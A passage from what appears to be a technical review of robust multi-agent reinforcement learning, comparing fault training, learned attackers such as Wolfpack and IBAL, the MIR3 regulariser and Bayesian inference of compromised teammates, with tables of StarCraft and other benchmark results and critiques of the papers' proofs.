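| **Traffic Junction** | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 | 11.1% | −40.1 ± 2.2 | −24.9 ± 0.8 | 37.8% |
| **Foraging** | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 44.6% | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 3.2% |
| **SimpleTag** | 395 ± 15 | 480 ± 26 | 21.4% | 347 ± 19 | 420 ± 6 | 21.2% |
| **StarCraft 3m** | 1.14 ± 0.53 | 2.45 ± 0.46 | 114.9% | 2.57 ± 3.14 | 5.57 ± 1.74 | 116.7% |
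| **StarCraft 8m** | 4.18 ± 0.36 | 4.57 ± 0.45 | 9.3% | 5.08 ± 0.38 | 5.58 ± 0.54 | 9.8% |
| **StarCraft 2s3z** | 4.87 ± 0.03 | 6.08 ± 0.64 | 24.8% | 6.05 ± 0.35 | 7.31 ± 0.57 | 20.8% |

MARTA has the higher average in every row, but three runs is a small sample. On 3m, the standard deviation of plain VDN is larger than its mean, so the 116.7% gain could easily be due to chance. The clearest gains relative to the spread between runs are the two in SimpleTag and the one with VDN in Traffic Junction. A large percentage gain can also reflect a low starting point, as with QMIX on 3m.

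The base learner can matter as much as the fault training. In foraging, plain VDN scored 0.94, the same as QMIX with MARTA, although the VDN teams faced twice the fault rate (0.4 per step instead of 0.2). Fault training can also reduce performance during training. In Traffic Junction, QMIX with MARTA learned more slowly at first, and its return over all of training was 42% worse than plain QMIX's.

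Mguni and colleagues say they report each team's best checkpoint, or saved version, which tends to inflate the scores of noisy methods because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. However, the returns in the table are averages over the last five checkpoints. All the returns were measured under attack, so the table doesn't show how much nominal return the team gives up.

Each MARTA team used the same settings as its baseline, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how much better settings alone would have helped. Li and colleagues found in an empirical study of robustness that tuning alone brought substantial improvements. Early stopping and a high learning rate for the critic helped consistently, while the common practice of sharing one network among all agents could hurt.

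To test whether the timing of faults matters, Mguni and colleagues replaced the Switcher with a random trigger that picks each agent equally often. The learned Switcher led to much better performance. This is the most direct evidence for MARTA's central idea. However, the description doesn't specify that the random trigger caused faults at the same rate as the Switcher, so some of the difference may come from the number of faults rather than their timing.

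They also compared MARTA with the Bayesian method of Li, Guo and colleagues, in which agents infer which teammate is compromised. When only one fixed agent could fail, at the same rate in training and testing, the two methods performed about equally well. When any agent could fail at any step during testing, MARTA did better in all four environments. The second test favors MARTA because the Bayesian method assumes that the same agent stays compromised for a whole episode, and evidence about which agent failed at one step is of little use if a different agent fails at the next.

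### Agents that crash and stop

A fault that lasts for the whole episode leaves no timing to learn, and simpler training schedules may be enough. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, let each agent crash with probability α at the start of an episode. A crashed agent then stands still or acts at random until the end. A "coach" sets α during training. It can keep α fixed, raise it steadily from zero, or adapt it to the team's performance by the rule

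α ← α + ρ (I − α)

where I is 1 if the team's performance reaches a chosen threshold and 0 if it doesn't, and ρ is a small step size. With ρ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, a success raises α to 0.109 and a failure lowers it to 0.099. The rate settles where the share of successes equals α, so at a crash rate of 10% the team would be reaching its threshold only about one time in ten.

The coach also discards draws in which more than nα of the n agents crash, because these may be too hard to learn from. Taken literally, this rule means a team of eight would have no crashes until α reached 1/8.

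A grid with two agents and two buttons shows why the training helps. Each agent sees only its own position, and the team has 20 steps to touch both buttons. After ordinary QMIX training, each agent goes to the nearer button. If one crashes, the other touches its own button and then wanders. With the adaptive coach, the healthy agent goes on to the second button. It can do this without detecting the crash, because checking the other button makes sense whenever the partner might have failed. In StarCraft battles with crashed agents that acted at random, Zhao and colleagues found that the adaptive schedule gave more stable results across crash rates than the other two.

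Training may not need to include failures if teammates can see that an agent has gone. Lamenza, de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, trained simulated drones to collect data from ground sensors. A drone that fails disappears permanently, and the others immediately stop seeing it. During learning, the failed drone's value estimate ends with its last reward, while the survivors' estimates continue with the smaller team.

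Lamenza and colleagues varied the team size between one and eight drones each episode, which amounts to randomly dropping agents before the episode starts. Because a team of eight produces eight times as much experience per step as a single drone, they made small teams more common. About 37% of episodes began with one drone and 5% with eight. This raised the success rate of single drones by 9.7 percentage points compared with choosing all sizes equally often.

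They then trained three policies with different failure rates and tested each at all three rates.

| Failure probability per drone and step in training | Success rate across the tests | Mean completion time without failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6–99.7% | 31.2 s |
| 0.0005 | 98.9–99.1% | 36.2 s |
| 0.002 | 99.6% | 32.9 s |

Training with failures brought no consistent benefit. The policy trained with rare failures was the slowest, but this may be chance, since each row comes from a single training run. Varying the team size during training mattered far more. Lamenza and colleagues compared a policy trained only with five drones to one trained with varying numbers of drones, both without failures. In tests with five drones, the fixed-size policy's success rate fell sharply as failures became more frequent, while the other policy's stayed high, even when every drone but one failed after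 the first step.

This works because a team of five that loses a drone faces a task it already knows, collecting the remaining data with four. The simulator also always kept at least one drone flying. By contrast, a robot that freezes while holding one end of a crate, or keeps acting at random, still affects the task, and its teammates may not know that it has failed. Dropping agents from training episodes wouldn't prepare a team for such failures, but Zhao and colleagues' crashes and MARTA's faults would.

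## Training against learned attackers

Mguni and colleagues' Switcher learns when a fault is worth the penalty it incurs. Many other methods use a two-stage loop to train an attacker that takes over some team members.

1. Freeze the team's policies, and train an attacker that controls some of the agents to make the shared reward as low as possible.
2. Freeze the attacker, and train the team to earn as much as it can while the attacker interferes.

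The loop then returns to the first stage with the new team. Pinto and colleagues (2017) used this approach for single simulated robots in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL).

### A frozen opponent is part of the environment

While the team is frozen, only the attacker learns. Suppose the team's policy π depends only on the current state and the attacker controls group B. If the attacker executes u in state s, the probability of reaching state s′ is

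P(s′ | s, u) = Σ π(a | s) T(s′ | s, (a₋B, u))

where the sum runs over the team's planned joint actions a. The team's choices are now part of the transition function, so the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the team's reward reversed. Q-learning or any other single-agent method can solve it, even if the attacker controls several agents. If the healthy agents remember earlier observations, as agents with local views usually do, the state in this formula has to include their memories.

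Freezing the attacker simplifies the team's problem in the same way. If the attacker turns plan a into the executed action ā with probability μ(ā | s, a), then planning a leads to s′ with probability

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ μ(ā | s, a) T(s′ | s, ā)

The team again has an ordinary cooperative task, in which some of its plans have unexpected results. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this for an attacker with a limited number of attacks per episode, by treating the number of attacks left as a hidden part of the state. Any cooperative method, such as QMIX, can therefore train the team without modification.

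This result covers only one fixed attacker. It doesn't imply that the team will be robust to an attacker it hasn't encountered in training, or that repeated rounds of the loop will converge.

### Cycling, overfitting and excessive caution

A small made-up game shows how the loop can fail. A team has to get past two doors, and a compromised robot can block one of them. The attacker picks a door without seeing the team's choice. A long detour avoids both doors.

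| | Attacker blocks left | Attacker blocks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Team goes left** | 0 | 1 |
| **Team goes right** | 1 | 0 |
| **Team takes the detour** | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the first attacker blocks the left door, the retrained team goes right. The next attacker blocks the right door, the team switches to the left one, and the cycle repeats forever. Each new team earns 1 against the attacker it trained with and 0 against the next. The detour has the highest worst-case reward, but the team never learns it, because going through the open door always earns more against a single known attacker.

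Keeping old attackers in training breaks the cycle. If each training episode draws one of the two attackers at random, going through either door earns the team 0.5 on average, so the team learns to take the detour. AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, used a larger version of this idea. According to *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), its main agents trained in a league with past versions, to prevent forgetting, and with "exploiters" that targeted the main agents' weaknesses.

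Stopping the loop after one round doesn't help, because the team then overfits to one attacker's strategy. A pool of attackers reduces overfitting only if its members differ, since the team learns no more from ten attackers that all block the left door than from one.

The pool can also make the team too cautious. A team that always takes the detour earns 0.6 even when there is no attacker and it could earn 1. If an attacker blocks a random door in only a share p of the training episodes, going through a door earns 1 − p/2 on average, which is better than the detour as long as p is below 0.8. Designers therefore limit how often or how strongly the attacker interferes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) restrains the adversary at first and makes training harder in stages. This also helps the team learn, because a team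 that loses every episode to a strong attacker gets little information about which actions are better.

### From hostile partners to attacker populations

M3DDPG (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019), one of the first multi-agent methods, trains each agent to do well when all its partners act to hurt it, without using a separate attacker. Finding the partners' worst actions exactly would be slow, so M3DDPG moves their actions a small step in the direction that lowers the agent's estimated value. This prepares an agent better for partners that deviate slightly than for a partner that does the opposite of what was planned.

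Phan and colleagues (2020, 2021) trained teams in which some agents tried to raise the shared reward and the others tried to lower it. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) describes the 2020 setting as a game between two competing teams. Li, Guo and colleagues argue that these methods produce conservative policies because they treat every agent as a potential adversary.

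Later methods addressed overfitting with several attackers. RAP (Vinitsky and colleagues, 2020) extends RARL by drawing an attacker at random from a population. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues' method, ROMANCE, also evolves the population so that its members stay different. Its attackers learn when to strike and which agent to hit, and they replace the victim's action with the one that has the lowest individual Q-value. They minimise

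(average loss that is lower when the attacks do more harm) − α × (difference between the attackers)

where α sets how much diversity counts. A statistical distance called the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the attackers differ.

### The Wolfpack attack

All of ROMANCE's attackers target one agent at a time, so its teams can learn to help the agent under attack. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attacker that also targets the agents that help. It uses the team's joint Q-function to choose which agents to attack and which actions to make them take.

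1. It picks a first victim at random and executes the action that gives the lowest joint Q-value, given what the others plan.
2. It calculates how far the joint Q-value has fallen. It then works out how one learning step to make up the loss would change every other agent's Q-function.
3. It selects the m agents whose preferences among actions would change most. These are the agents it expects to respond to the attack.
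4. It overwrites the actions of those m agents for the next three steps, again choosing the actions with the lowest joint Q-value.

The attacker may do this once or twice per episode, depending on the task, for a total of four or eight attacked steps. On 8m, a StarCraft battle with eight marines on each side, m is three. On MMM, where the team has ten units, including one that heals the others, m is four.

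To time the attack, a Transformer network predicts the coming states and observations. From these, the attacker estimates the total fall in Q-value, D, if it started at each of the next 20 steps. It starts now with probability

e^(D₀/T) / (e^(D₀/T) + e^(D₁/T) + … + e^(D₁₉/T))

where D₀ is the fall from starting now, and the temperature T sets how strongly the attacker favours the worst moments. Suppose there were only two possible moments, with a fall of 2 now and 3 later. The attacker would start now with a probability of 12% at T = 0.5 and 47.5% at T = 10, and would almost never do so at T = 0.1. In tests on 8m and MMM, T = 0.5 produced the most robust teams. Lower values made the attacker strike at the same few moments again and again, and higher ones wasted attacks on moments that hardly mattered.

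The WALL defence takes a QMIX team that has trained for a million steps and trains it for another three million under Wolfpack attacks, using the ordinary QMIX update. The two stages of the loop merge because the attacker changes whenever the team's Q-function does. The result for a fixed attacker therefore doesn't show that this training converges, although Lee and colleagues cite it for that purpose.

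WALL also does not clearly distinguish planned actions from executed ones. The update as printed estimates the value of planning an action, including the chance that the attacker overwrites it, but the attacker needs the value of executing the action. The two values should usually be close, because the attacker interferes in only a few steps per episode.

### How WALL performs against other attackers

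Lee and colleagues tested WALL on six StarCraft battles with teams of three to ten units, and they report win rates instead of returns. The table shows average win rates over the six battles, in per cent, with five training runs per method.

| Team trained against | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody (plain QMIX)** | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
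| **Random attacks** | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| **One learned attacker (RARL)** | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| **A random draw from several (RAP)** | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| **Evolved attackers (ROMANCE)** | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| **Wolfpack (WALL)** | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

The test attackers came from separate training runs, so no team had faced them before. For WALL, the Wolfpack column shows robustness to a new attacker of a familiar kind. WALL never trained against random or evolved attackers, so they are a harder test of its generalisation, but it still outperformed the teams that had trained against them.

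The results support the case for varied attackers. Against evolved attackers, teams trained with ROMANCE won most often, followed by RAP and then RARL. But training against simple random attacks prepared a team for Wolfpack better than any of these three methods did, perhaps because a team learns similar things from any attacker that hits one agent at a time. On 8m and MMM, evolved attackers also did no more damage to plain QMIX than random attacks did.

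RARL's lower win rate without attacks could come from excessive caution or from unstable training. In one battle, its win rate averaged 84.0%, with a standard deviation of 33.7 percentage points between runs. Four runs at 99% and one at 24% would produce about these figures.

Part of Wolfpack's strength comes from attacking more agents. On 8m, one Wolfpack attack overwrites up to 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 actions in four steps, whereas an attacker that targets one agent at a time can overwrite only four. The choice of victims also matters. Attacking the agents nearest to the first victim did less damage than attacking the predicted rescuers, and training against it produced less robust teams.

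Training against a stronger attacker can produce a less robust team. On MMM, choosing the first victim to maximize harm, instead of at random, made the attack slightly stronger but the trained teams less robust. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference in robustness to the greater variety of random victims. On 8m, attacking four rescuers instead of three also made the team learn worse.

### Randomising what the agents see

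Overfitting is also a problem when the attacker tampers with observations. If an attacker always shifts a robot's position reading one cell to the left, the robot can learn to shift it back, which doesn't help against any other error. The robot can't rely on a fixed correction like this if the shift is random.

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) train teams against an adversary that randomises. They argue that existing methods overfit to particular perturbations and ignore what is known about the policy being trained. They tested their method on StarCraft II and autonomous driving, and report that it withstands various perturbations of observations, outperforms earlier methods and still performs well without perturbation.

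Because this adversary never overwrites an action, the results may not carry over to a team that loses control of a member.

### Cutting the links between agents

Wolfpack and ROMANCE both use the team's Q-function to find harmful actions, but the Q-function that QMIX learns can be misleading. QMIX requires the joint Q-value never to fall when an agent's individual Q-value rises, so it must rank an agent's actions in the same order regardless of what its partners do. In the crate game, robot A should lift if B lifts but push if B waits, which QMIX can't represent. An attacker that uses these estimates may pick an action that does little harm. In StarCraft, such attackers often make their victims move back and forth.

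Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the attacker a different objective. Their method, IBAL, splits the team into two groups and trains it against an attacker that tries to stop the groups from influencing each other. It measures influence by mutual information,

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

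where the entropy H measures uncertainty. The formula gives how much learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. For example, if two robots always follow the same hidden coin toss, seeing one robot's choice reveals the other's, and their mutual information is one bit. If they toss separate coins, it is zero.

At the start of each episode, IBAL draws k uniformly from 0 to K and puts k randomly chosen agents in the smaller group.

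- It hides the groups from each other by setting parts of each agent's observation to zero. It chooses the parts that reveal most about the other group's actions. When it separates one marine from the other seven on 8m, it hides 35 of the marine's 80 observed numbers, as many as describe its teammates.
- With some probability at each step, it replaces the smaller group's actions with those that its model rates as least informative about the other group's actions. In StarCraft, the victims usually retreat.

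IBAL draws the probability of an action attack at random between 1/K and an upper limit. Whenever the team wins at least 80% of its battles, the upper limit rises by a tenth, up to 1. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' coach, IBAL never makes training easier again. The schedule has no effect in the three smaller battles, where K is 1 and the lower limit is already 1. In those battles, half the training episodes have no attack, and in the rest one agent is out of control at every step. In the larger battles K is 4, so one episode in five has no attack.

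The action attack measures influence as the mutual information between the two groups' actions, given the team's whole history. When agents decide separately, the true value is always zero. Each agent chooses using only its own history and its own randomness, so once the whole history is known, one agent's choice gives no further information about another's. In practice, the attacker uses a neural network's estimate, which can differ from zero because the network doesn't predict the agents' choices perfectly. The attack may still be effective, but it isn't clear that it minimises influence as defined.

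The team starts as a plain QMIX team and trains for 10 million steps with QMIX's ordinary update. Lee and colleagues extend the theorem about fixed attackers to cover a fixed attacker that changes both observations and actions. The printed transition formula uses the planned action where it should use the executed one, but the proof ends with the correct version. As with WALL, the attacker changes during training, so the theorem doesn't show that the whole process converges.

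### How IBAL performs against other attackers

The next table shows Lee and colleagues' win rates, in per cent, averaged over the same six StarCraft battles. In the last column, one randomly chosen agent is missing and there is no attacker.

| Team trained against | No attack | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One agent missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody (plain QMIX)** | 97 | 68 | 40 | 6 | 25 |
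| **Evolved attackers (ROMANCE)** | 98 | 89 | 64 | 14 | 40 |
| **Wolfpack (WALL)** | 98 | 92 | 92 | 14 | 38 |
| **Interaction-breaking (IBAL)** | 99 | 93 | 86 | 86 | 80 |

The test attackers again used random seeds that the teams hadn't encountered in training. IBAL never trained against evolved attackers or Wolfpack, yet it did slightly better than ROMANCE and WALL against evolved attackers. It came close to WALL against Wolfpack, though WALL won more often in four of the six battles.

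WALL's drop from 92% to 14% shows that a policy robust to several known attacks may still fail against a new one. But the interaction-breaking attack is also much stronger than Wolfpack. In the three smaller battles, it controls its victim for the whole episode, while Wolfpack interferes for four or eight steps. The interaction-breaking attack also hides teammates from each other, which WALL's training never does. The drop therefore doesn't show that broken coordination is its main cause.

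The results with a missing agent are the most relevant to ordinary failures. IBAL wins 80% of these battles, about twice as many as ROMANCE or WALL. IBAL was not trained on this test, but its training was similar in that victims retreat from the fight and disappear from their teammates' view. With one of three marines missing, even IBAL wins only 25%, which may be close to the best that two marines can do against three. On 8m, removing either the observation attack or the action attack from training clearly worsened results in the missing-agent test.

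The trained teams also learn behaviours suited to unreliable partners. On 8m, a healthy marine moves forward to hold the front line when a weakened one comes under attack. On MMM, if the attacker drives the healing unit away, wounded units go to the healer, recover and return to the fight. QMIX rarely learns such behaviour in ordinary training.

IBAL also did well outside these six battles. In foraging with ten agents, plain QMIX's success rate fell from 97% without attacks to 56% under the interaction-breaking attack, while IBAL's fell only from 96% to 95%. On SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft tests with random units and starting positions, IBAL won more often than plain QMIX even without attacks. In one of the three SMACv2 scenarios, IBAL's win rate was 78% without attacks and 49% under attack, compared with 61% and 11% for QMIX. Neither comparison includes ROMANCE or WALL, so these results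 don't show that IBAL is better than the strongest earlier defences on those tasks.

IBAL doesn't need a joint Q-function, so it also works with methods that train policies directly, such as MAPPO. Adding it to MAPPO raised the win rate on 8m under the interaction-breaking attack from 5% to 95% and left the win rate without an attack almost unchanged.

WALL and IBAL come from the same research group, which also ran the comparisons with earlier methods. Both require the designer to choose how many agents the attacker may control and how strong it may be, and to tune these limits for each task. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) argues that approximating or enumerating the possible threats takes a lot of computation and can reduce robustness. It proposes limiting the mutual information in the team's own policies instead of training against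 every threat.

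## Making policies robust without simulated attackers

Training against every group of agents that might fail takes a lot of computation, and treating every partner as hostile makes a team too cautious. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* adds that methods such as RoM-Q, which consider each group separately, train so little on each one that the simulated attackers stay weak.

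The researchers checked this by testing several such teams against the attackers from their training and then against new attackers trained to exploit the finished teams. The teams did well against the familiar attackers but failed against the new ones.

Their alternative, MIR3, leaves attackers out of training and instead changes the team's training objective. They compare this to how people drive, keeping a safe distance from all cars rather than rehearsing for every kind of reckless driver.

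### Penalising dependence on the history

When a compromised agent misbehaves, the effects appear in its teammates' observations and so become part of their histories. MIR3 therefore penalises the mutual information, which IBAL measures between groups of agents, between an agent's own history h and its action a:

I(h; a) = H(a) − H(a | h)

For two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty H is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

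Suppose one of two doors is open, with equal probability. Robot B can see which one and heads for it, but robot A can only watch B. The team scores 1 if A picks the open door. If A always follows B, A's choice has one bit of uncertainty before B moves and none after, so the mutual information between B's move and A's choice is one bit. If A follows B 90% of the time and otherwise picks the other door, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after B moves, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The last row of the table adds a side gate that is always open but scores only 0.9. In the attacked case, a compromised B heads for the closed door.

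| Robot A's policy | Mutual information (bits) | Nominal return | Attacked return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always follows B** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Follows B 90% of the time** | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Tosses a coin** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Always takes the side gate** | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

MIR3 maximises the expected sum of

rₜ − λ I(hₜ; aₜ)

where λ sets the price of each bit. Without the side gate, A would follow B 99.9% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 80% of the time at λ = 0.5. With the gate, A switches to it once λ exceeds about 0.1. The penalty works well here because there is a plan that earns nearly as much and doesn't rely on B. Without such a plan, it only trades nominal return for attacked return.

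The penalty also applies to useful reactions that have nothing to do with teammates. If A could see the open door directly, using that information would incur the same one-bit penalty as following B.

In training, a neural network estimates the mutual information, and the algorithm subtracts λ times the estimate from the reward, leaving the rest of the learning method unchanged. The researchers combined MIR3 with QMIX, MAPPO and MADDPG, which trains a separate policy for each agent using central critics. QMIX and MADDPG learn deterministic policies, for which H(a | h) is zero apart from exploration. The mutual information then equals H(a), so the penalty pushes agents to rely on a few actions that are useful in most situations, such as advancing and attacking in StarCraft.

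The journal version of *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2025) replaces the histories with the global state to save computation, and claims that this still gives an upper bound on the mutual information. It actually gives a lower bound. Agents choose their actions from their histories, so the state can't contain more information about those actions than the histories do.

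### The claimed lower bound on robustness

The researchers want a policy that does well both with and without attacks. Their target J is the nominal return plus the worst-case attacked return averaged over possible groups of compromised agents, with a bonus for randomness in the policy. They claim that

J ≥ E Σ [rₜ − λ I(hₜ; aₜ)]

so that training without attackers raises a lower bound on J.

The proof models the team as favouring actions with high Q-values and the attacker as favouring actions with low ones. It then assumes that every history is equally likely when averaged over all the groups, which lets the entropy terms combine into the mutual information. The researchers acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that the assumption may fail. Their own tests, with one or two compromised agents, violate this assumption.

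A more basic problem is that the bound would hold just as well for a penalty unrelated to teammates. To reach the final line, the proof drops the rewards that the team earns under attack, which is valid only if they can't be negative. But if rewards are never negative and the set of actions is finite, J is at least the nominal return, and therefore at least the nominal return minus any penalty. The bound thus gives no reason to expect that reducing mutual information will raise the attacked return, and the case for MIR3 rests on its experiments.

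### MIR3 in StarCraft and on real robots

The researchers trained teams for six StarCraft battles, froze them, and then trained a worst-case attacker against each team, with each agent in turn as the victim. Because one compromised agent made the standard battles unwinnable, they gave the teams extra units, such as four marines against three. MIR3 performed best under attack in all six battles, with both MADDPG and QMIX. It also performed best with two compromised agents and in simulated quadrotor swarms.

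The result was similar for random faults. In two battles, the researchers made each agent repeat its previous action with probability 0.3 at every step. MIR3 performed better than both plain MADDPG and the methods that prepare for worst-case partners.

In the physical test, ten small wheeled robots had to gather in a two-by-two-metre arena while a hostile one tried to stop them. The policies came straight from simulation, and each method had ten runs from the same starting positions. MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than the best alternative's. Plain MADDPG failed completely, and under the other methods the hostile robot still misled one or more teammates. Friction and localisation errors also differed from the simulation, so the 14.29% doesn't measure resistance to the hostile robot alone.

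The method takes little computation. In the simulated gathering task, an epoch of training took 0.63 seconds with MIR3, 0.61 with plain MADDPG, and between 1.57 and 2.82 with the methods that model threats. The overhead was larger in a battle of nine against eight, where MIR3 added 55% to MADDPG's training time.

The comparison doesn't include ROMANCE, whose varied attackers were among the strongest opponents available for training. The researchers also expect MIR3 to do worse than direct training against an attacker if the team can fail in only a few ways.

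### Limiting how sharply a policy reacts

Instead of discouraging every reaction, a designer can discourage abrupt ones. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, do this with a method called ERNIE. It favours policies with a small Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the action probabilities can change between two states:

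Σ |π(a | s) − π(a | s′)| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

Suppose a robot brakes when a teammate comes within one metre. If its probability of braking jumps from 0 to 1 within a centimetre, L is 200 per metre. If the probability rises evenly over a metre, L is 2, and a one-centimetre sensor error shifts the probability by only one percentage point.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that if each observation is off by at most ε and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the return changes by at most

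2Lε / (1 − γ)²

With L = 2, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 4, while possible returns run from −10 to 10. With γ = 0.99 it is 400, more than the whole range of possible returns, so the guarantee is useless for long tasks.

During training, ERNIE searches for a small change to each observation that greatly alters the policy's output, and penalises that alteration. The perturbation is still a kind of adversary, but it only changes inputs and never controls an agent. Treating the policy and the perturbation as equal opponents can make training unstable, because a small change in one may cause a large change in the other. Bukharin and colleagues instead update the policy in a way that accounts for how the perturbation will change in response.

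A smooth policy should help when a partner's failure only slightly changes what its teammates observe, but a robot that freezes in a doorway changes their observations a great deal. For malicious teammates, Bukharin and colleagues therefore also penalize the difference between the team's Q-value for the planned joint action and its Q-value after a few agents' actions change.

In the crate game, if robot B is unreliable, "both lift" can fall from 12 to −18, a gap of 30, while "both push" can fall from 6 to 0. A team that subtracts w times the gap from each plan's value will prefer pushing once w exceeds 1/4. This is the same switching point as with κ, because

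(1 − κ) Q + κ min Q = Q − κ (Q − min Q)

The penalty helps only if it changes the plan. If it just flattens the learned Q-function, it hides the danger, because the crate will tip over regardless of what the network estimates.

In tests on traffic lights and simple moving particles, ERNIE made teams more robust to noise, changed dynamics and malicious actions. It did less well in tests by other groups. MIR3 beat it against worst-case teammates. Lee and colleagues, who devised the Wolfpack attack, found that their own WALL teams did better than ERNIE's with and without attacks when all methods used VDN. However, their description of ERNIE covers only the penalty on observations, so the comparison may not test the extension for malicious teammates.

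### Preparing for a wrong environment model

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) addresses environments that differ from the training simulator, such as a new climate for a heating controller. As in a robust Markov decision process, the method maximises the worst-case return over a set of transition laws near the simulator's. This is difficult because each deployed agent follows its own Q-function, and agents that each prepare for their own worst case may prepare for different environments.

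Qu and colleagues give an example with two agents and two possible environment models.

| Joint action | Value in model 1 | Value in model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(1, 1)** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **(1, 2)** | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **(2, 1)** | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **(2, 2)** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If each agent minimises its own share of the value over the two models and then picks its best action, the agents play (2, 1), which guarantees only 0.6. Qu and colleagues instead derive all the individual Q-functions from the one model that is worst for the team. This works if a single model can be the worst for every joint action, which requires a rectangular set. The two models in the example don't form a rectangular set. The agents play (2, 1) if they use only model 1 and (1, 2) if they use only model 2, and neither is the robust choice.

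In one version of the method, the environment follows the simulator with probability 1 − ρ and does anything at all otherwise. If the worst outcome is a failure state worth zero, the learning target becomes

r + γ(1 − ρ) Q(h′, a′)

where h′ is the next joint history and a′ the team's best joint action there. This is the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor. For γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the new factor is 0.891.

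The robust Q-values are a lower bound on the true ones if the real environment lies in the set. The set can cover some loss of control. If the team loses an agent with probability κ at each step, the next state follows the planned distribution with probability 1 − κ, so the resulting distribution lies in the set whenever ρ is at least κ. But the set leaves the reward function unchanged, so in the crate game, where the damage is an immediate loss of reward, the team would still choose "both lift". Covering an agent lost for the whole episode would require ρ = 1, and the target would then not depend on the future at all.

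Even for brief failures, the rule reduces the future value of every plan by the same share, whether the failed agent could ruin the plan or hardly affect it. The κ-operator distinguishes these cases because it considers the actions the failed agent could take.

In a simulated building with a new climate and season, the version of the method that bounds the total change in transition probabilities raised the normalised reward from 0.44 to 0.63 with VDN and from 0.65 to 0.73 with QTRAN, another method for combining Q-functions. The gain with QMIX, from 0.48 to 0.52, was within the margin of error. In a StarCraft battle with noisy readings of enemy positions, a small ρ raised the win rate, but a large value made agents too cautious. No test involved a failed agent, and Qu and colleagues treat hostile teammates as a separate problem.

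### The cost in coordination

Agents that react less to their teammates will probably coordinate less well, and several other learning methods reward mutual information between agents to strengthen coordination. But the MIR3 researchers argue that tight coordination can also spread one agent's failure through the team.

Contrary to the objection, MIR3's performance without attacks did not drop in the StarCraft battles, the quadrotor tasks or the simulated gathering task. In a battle of four marines against three, small penalties slightly improved it, but above λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ performance collapsed both with and without attacks. The researchers chose exactly that value for MADDPG in StarCraft and one ten times smaller for the gathering task, so a designer has to tune λ carefully.

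The gathering task suggests why the penalty can reduce cooperative performance so little. Robots trained with plain MADDPG learned to form a tight group first and wait for the rest to join. That works if every robot joins, but a hostile robot never does. In simulation, robots trained with MIR3 chased the hostile robot together instead, although they had never met an attacker in training. Not waiting did not hurt their performance when all the robots cooperated.

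Qu and colleagues found that robust training didn't necessarily lower returns in the training environment and sometimes raised them. They suggest that robust training reduces the errors agents make when they act separately on partial information. Bukharin and colleagues also report greater robustness without lower efficiency.

These results don't settle the objection for tasks in which a teammate's behaviour carries information that nobody else has. The StarCraft teams had extra units, which may have allowed looser coordination. In the nine-against-eight battle, MIR3's agents sometimes failed to attack the same enemy when one of them was compromised. A task like the two-door one without the side gate, where only one robot can see the way, would be a harder test.

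## Inferring which teammate is compromised

MIR3 makes an agent react less to all its teammates, healthy or not. An agent that tracks each teammate's behavior can instead work closely with the reliable ones and guard against the unreliable one. Li, Guo and colleagues train agents to do this, whereas Sun and Wang's learner never identifies the compromised agents.

### Types and beliefs

In the Bayesian model, every agent has a hidden type, healthy or compromised. A random draw fixes the types at the start of the episode, and an attacker then chooses all the actions of the compromised agent. Each healthy agent holds a belief, which is the probability it assigns to each possible set of types given its own history of observations and actions. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

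new odds = old odds × P(action | compromised) / P(action | healthy)

Suppose robot A starts with a belief of 0.1 that robot B is compromised, or odds of 1 to 9. At each step, a healthy B does something unusual with probability 0.05, and a compromised B with probability 0.6. One unusual action multiplies the odds by 12 and raises the belief to 0.57. A second raises it to 0.94. An ordinary action multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42, so it would lower the initial belief to 0.04.

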